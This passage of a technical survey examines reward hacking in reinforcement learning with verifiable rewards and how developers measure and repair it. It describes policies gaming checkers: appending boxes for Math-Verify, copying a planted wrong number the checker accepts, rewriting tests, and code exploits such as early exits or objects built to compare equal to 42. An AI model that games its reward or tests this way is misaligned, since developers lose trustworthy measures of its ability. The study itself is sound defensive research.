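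The choice of reader also affects whether training appears to let a model solve new problems. Chang and colleagues drew 256 responses to each GSM8K question from Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after training. Under the strict reader's scoring, the trained model solved 49 questions that the untrained model had never solved, and lost 5. When Math-Verify scored the same responses, the trained model gained 3 and lost 10, a difference small enough to be chance.

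## Trials of repairs to the reward and the report

Scoring stored outputs with two readers measures a format gain after training has produced it. Developers can also act earlier, by changing the reward so that it accepts fewer wrong answers or rejects fewer right ones. Each of these repairs has a drawback, and most have been tested only a few times.

### Format as a condition of payment

DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned points for format whether or not its answer was correct. A developer can instead reward only answers that are both correct and in the required format. The reward is then the product of correctness and format, each scored 0 or 1, rather than their weighted sum.

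Under the condition, a wrong answer earns nothing, however well the policy formats it. A right answer in the wrong format also earns nothing, so the condition can favour guessing more than a small format bonus does. Suppose that working through a problem gives the right answer 50% of the time and produces a boxed answer before the token limit 60% of the time, while a quick guess is right 32% of the time and always boxed. If format and correctness are independent, working earns 0.30 on average under the condition and guessing earns 0.32. With a bonus of weight 0.1, working earns 0.51 and guessing 0.39. A long enough token limit would fix the problem, because working could then earn up to 0.50 under the condition.

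Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried subtracting penalties for bad form. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on medical multiple-choice questions, with a prompt that asked for reasoning in one pair of tags and the chosen letter in another. Their reward was

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{leak}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{preamble}}$$

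The answer term is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The leak penalty applies when the text in the reasoning tags closely resembles a phrase such as "the correct answer is", which suggests that the model skipped the reasoning. The preamble penalty applies when the model writes too many words before those tags.

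Tarek and Beheshti trained on 1,000 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They tested on 200 other MedQA questions and 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro. In the table, violations are responses that trigger either penalty.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA violations | Health accuracy | Health violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Trained without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
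| Trained with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Trained without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Trained with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |

The penalties reduced Qwen's violations on both tests. They helped Llama on MedQA but not on the health questions, where violations rose and accuracy fell. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because training and evaluation used the same rules to detect violations, so a model that had learned to evade those rules would look repaired. The untrained Qwen model also scored well below the 25% expected from guessing on MedQA, so much of its rise to 40% may come from answers that the parser could now find.

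The reward adds a full point for correct formatting when the answer is wrong, the same amount it adds for correctness when the format is right. The policy therefore learns mostly about format on questions it cannot solve. The published formula also does not specify a reward for a right answer in the wrong format, which is the case where strict and lenient rewards differ.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

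Rule-based checkers seldom accept wrong math answers, so a developer can trust their acceptances and review only their rejections. Xu and colleagues built TinyV to do this review. They took the rejected answers from their audit, added equivalent answers that a language model had written in other forms, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 159,000 examples, half of them right and half wrong. TinyV receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs "True" or "False".

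The team then trained two models with GRPO on 5,000 problems where the rules had produced false negatives. The table compares rules alone with rules followed by TinyV.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
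| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

The average gains were 2.6 and 2.8 points, and TinyV added about 6% to the time for each training step. Much of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, 250 questions the team chose because the rules had wrongly rejected at least one answer to each. Without it, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These smaller figures may understate the benefit, because the rule-based checker graded the other three tests, and training on rules alone more strongly rewards the answer forms that checker accepts.

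A developer could also avoid false negatives by training only on problems with simple answers. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR, graded by rules alone. On HardVerify-Math, these models scored 5.6 and 6.8 points lower than models trained with the same rules on the problems with awkward answers. The two sets of problems differ in other ways, so the type of answer may not explain the whole gap.

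TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can add false positives but not remove them. Gupta and Joshi point out that its false positive rate is unknown. TinyV was trained on ordinary attempts at problems, and nobody has tested whether it would accept a brace or an empty opening phrase, as other judges did. A version that wrote an analysis before its verdict gave similar results but lengthened training from 18.7 hours to 53.7.

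### A better classifier as the reward

Replacing the rules with a trained judge has improved training less than the judge's accuracy would suggest. For *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 19 language models to 24 benchmarks, labelled them with the help of GPT-4o and human annotators, and fine-tuned 14 judges on them. A 3-billion-parameter xVerify model was right on 97.3% of the test set, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify. But when the developers used xVerify as a training reward, it improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points, according to Gupta and Joshi.

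Question type explains part of the difference. Math-Verify judged 86.7% of the math responses correctly, but only 53.8% of the multiple-choice responses, which it was not designed for. The xVerify model scored 96.2% on math, only 9.5 points higher.

The policy can also reduce verifier errors by changing its output format. Gupta and Joshi report that policies learned to append `\boxed{}` to satisfy Math-Verify. This leaves the better classifier with fewer errors to correct than a test on fixed responses would suggest.

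A judge's accuracy still matters when it is low. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy scoring lower than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. They also cite a study in which a checklist-based judge trained better policies than specialised reward models did, even though it was less accurate.

### Correcting for known error rates

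If a checker's errors are random and a developer knows their rates, a change to the reward can undo their average effect. With r as the checker's reward and J as Youden's index, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

Suppose FPR is 0.1 and FNR is 0.3, so J is 0.6. An accepted response gets a reward of 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.17. Correct responses average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or 1.0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17, or zero. The correction widens the gap between the two rewards to 1/J, so it also magnifies chance fluctuations when J is small.

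GRPO would cancel this correction, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages with or without it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) therefore adds a separate adjustment for the standard deviation. In Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J and restores the average size of an error-free update. The paper reports gains of up to 6.7 points in math and 1.5 in code. Some of that gain may come from making up for the team's choice to train without clipping. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised the uncorrected score by about 6 points.

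Multiplying every advantage by the same number does not change which responses training favours. This rescaling helps mainly when a penalty holds the policy near its reference model, because checker errors weaken the reward but not the penalty. It cannot stop a policy from exploiting a trigger, because a wrong answer that the checker accepts gets the same corrected reward as a right one.

Gupta and Joshi also describe a correction by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false negative rate. A small model estimates that rate during training by rechecking about 10% of the rejected responses. When the false negatives depended on format, the correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over rules alone, roughly as much as TinyV did.

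The method failed when Zhu and Kang replaced answer keys with the model's own wrong answers, even though they gave it the true error rates. To see why, suppose the key to Katy's problem is wrongly set to 78, the amount of water, and 80% of the policy's wrong answers are 78. The checker then rejects every right answer and accepts 80% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.8 for this problem. If one key in ten is wrong in this way and the rest are perfect, J averages 0.82 over all the problems. A correction based on that average makes the updates larger, including those on Katy's problem that push the policy towards 78.

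In Zhu and Kang's experiments, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answer keys were replaced with answers meant to be wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Only rechecking the keys helped. The replacements needed checking too, because 16.4% of them turned out to be right.

### Isolating the code grader

A code grader needs a different repair because the submitted program can produce the signals that the grader reads. For the sugar function, the harness could run the program in a separate process that cannot write to the tests, accept only a plain number from it, and compare that number with 42 somewhere the program cannot reach. An early exit would then return no number, and a printed success message would have no effect. The program could no longer pass by editing the test or returning an object built to compare as equal to 42. A function that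 always returns 42 would still pass, so the harness also needs hidden tests with other inputs.

Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the graders in Thaman's benchmark cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success unchanged. Thaman tested finished models, so the result does not show how a policy would behave over thousands of training steps against the hardened graders.

Other repairs target individual tasks. According to the same survey, Rajan's automated loop, which checked its repairs in isolated containers, fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In Zhang's experiments with weak tests, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives. Targeted repair costs little if an audit finds the right tasks, but it does not fix tasks the audit missed.

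### Reading the output or the activations

A small experiment compared two ways to detect a hack. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had to evaluate sums such as 25 − 12 − 18. The checker accepted both the right answer and the result of treating every minus sign as a plus, which here is 55. The policy never found this loophole on its own. The experimenter then put the accepted wrong number in the prompt as a previous attempt, added an example that copied such a number, and lengthened the sums to eight terms. Within about five training steps, the policy copied the number every time, and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

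The experimenter trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell copied answers from honest ones. It scored 0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But comparing the answer with the number in the prompt separated the two perfectly without a probe, and the size of the answer alone scored 0.98. The probe also gave no useful early warning, scoring only 0.565 before the model began to write.

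The experimenter then changed the reward so that a response also had to contain at least four lines with an equals sign. The checker did not test whether those lines were correct, so invented working followed by the copied number would have earned the reward. The policy almost never did this and instead did the arithmetic, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. This was one small model on an artificial task, and a stronger policy might learn to fake the working.

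A simple output check also requires someone to know or guess the loophole. Hacks that look like legitimate work are harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of artificial coding hacks in which a language model's F1 score for detection, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when the model compared ten responses at once. For hacks that depended on what the code meant, the score stayed between 0 and 0.4. Internal signals may be more useful for detecting those hacks, as in Wu and Tang's repair for policies that rewrote their tests.

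### Repairs tested against one kind of error

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies from before October 2026 and found that developers had tested almost every repair against only one kind of error. They tested corrections to the gradient against errors with known rates, and TinyV against the natural false negatives of a rule-based checker. Teams that hardened judges tested them against worthless strings. No study has yet shown that a repair can handle random errors, avoidable false negatives and exploitable false positives together.

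Fixing one error can introduce another. A second opinion reduces false negatives but may create a false positive that the policy can exploit. Stricter code tests may reject correct programs, even though they reduce false positives. The evidence also comes largely from Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the survey's 46 studies that trained a policy. Some of these models respond unusually well to rewards for format alone.

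### Separating capability from compliance

Developers still need to measure what training achieved after they repair the reward. Suppose a developer trains a model with a reward for boxed answers and compares it with its base model on 1,000 math problems. A grader that reads only boxed answers gives the base model a score of 40% and the trained model 70%. The table applies a series of checks to these invented scores.

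| Measurement | Base | Trained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-only reader, original prompt | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| Second reader, same outputs | 55% | 71% | 16 |
| Second reader, suitable prompts and limits | 61% | 72% | 11 |
| The same, corrected by human readers | 65% | 73% | 8 |
| Problems newer than the model | 30% | 34% | 4 |

The developer first saves every response with its prompt, the sampling settings and the exact version of the reader. The box-only reader finds an answer in 50% of the base model's responses and 95% of the trained model's. Of those answers, 80% of the base model's and 74% of the trained model's are right. The 30-point gain may therefore not reflect better mathematics, but the developer cannot tell from these figures how many right answers the reader missed.

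The developer scores the same responses with a second reader that also accepts answers stated in the text. Lyu counts a response with no readable answer as wrong, because a reader that skipped such responses could raise its accuracy by leaving out the hard questions. The second reader finds answers in 80% of the base model's responses and 97% of the trained model's, just within the 20-point difference that Lyu allows. The gain falls from 30 points to 16, so 14 points came from where the models put their answers. Rescoring takes no new training and runs on an ordinary processor. Unfinished responses and the second reader's mistakes can still affect the scores.

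**Suitable prompts and limits.** The developer chooses the best prompt for each model on a separate set of problems, then generates new responses with the same token limit and number of attempts for both. The base model gains 6 points and the trained model 1, so poor test conditions had accounted for another 5 points of the gap. In practice, when Tu and colleagues retested published models under common settings, Open-RS3's score on AIME 2024 fell from 46.7% to 30.9%, while a DAPO model's rose from 50.0% to 51.6%. The fairer comparison does not show what caused the remaining 11 points.

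**Control runs.** The developer trains two more copies of the base model for the same number of steps, rewarding one for any non-empty box and the other at random. With the second reader and suitable prompts, they score 65% and 61%, respectively. The random run matches the base model, so the training procedure alone does not explain the gain. The format run gains 4 points without an answer key, which leaves 7 points that depend on rewarding right answers. The 4 points may reflect more than formatting, since rewarding boxes can also teach a model to finish its work. Each kind of run needs several seeds (Tu and colleagues recommend at least three, with 95% intervals), which makes the control runs the most expensive part of the procedure.

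The next test's prompt asks for the answer after `####` instead of in a box. The trained model still scores 11 points higher than the base model under the second reader, so the improvement in its answers does not depend on the box. But the trained model follows the new request in only 55% of its responses, compared with 90% for the base model. It has acquired a habit of boxing answers and has not become better at following format requests in general. The test covers only one other convention, so it does not show how the model would handle the rest.

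People then judge the responses of the base model, the trained model and the format-trained model to 200 of the questions, without knowing which model wrote them. The developer sets the grading rules in advance. Chen and colleagues, for example, told their annotators to grade the final answer if a response revised an earlier one, and to mark a response wrong if it never settled on an answer or if it was irrelevant but happened to contain the reference answer.

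In this example, the people find eight right answers from the base model that the second reader missed, and two from each of the other models. This adds 4 points to the base model's score and 1 point to each of the others, so the gain over the base model falls by 3 points to 8, while the gain over the format-trained model stays at 7. With 200 questions, the 3-point correction has a 95% interval of about ±3 points. Estimating the gain from the human scores alone would be less precise, with an interval of about ±6 points if exactly one of the two main models were right on 40 of the questions. Human reading corrects the second reader's errors but not errors in the answer key.

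**New problems.** Finally, the developer tests both models on 300 problems published after the base model's training data ended. The gain is 4 points, with a 95% interval of about 0 to 8 if exactly one model is right on 36 of the problems. The models cannot have memorised these answers, but the new problems may be harder, so the smaller gain does not prove that they had memorised the old answers.

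Tu and colleagues tested for memorisation more directly by showing models only the first 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still correctly answered 58.0% of MATH-500 problems, but none from AIME 2025. Difficulty explains part of that gap, because the same model solved fewer than 10% of the AIME 2025 problems when Hochlehnert and colleagues showed it the full text. Qwen2.5 had not seen AIME 2025 in training, but a model trained in 2026 may have.

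Of the original 30 points, answer placement accounts for 14, prompts and limits for 5, the second reader's errors for 3, and format training alone for 1. The other 7 depend on rewarding right answers. The split depends partly on the order of the steps, because a better prompt would also have led the base model to box more of its answers.

### What to publish

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that covers many of these checks. They ask researchers to name the checker used in training, with its version and extraction settings, and to describe the evaluation grader separately. They also ask for separate false positive and false negative rates, measured on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. Measuring at both points would reveal a trigger that spreads during training.

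They also recommend plotting a trusted measure of correctness beside the training reward, and reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one. Reporting only the best checkpoint would hide a later collapse like the one in Huang and colleagues' run. For evaluation, they recommend testing more than one model family, running controls with random and format rewards, and using problems newer than the model.

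The protocol calls for researchers to release their code and the checker's verdicts, but not the full responses. A verdict records only whether the checker accepted an answer. Without the full response, nobody can apply a second reader or find out whether a rejected answer was correct but written outside the answer box.
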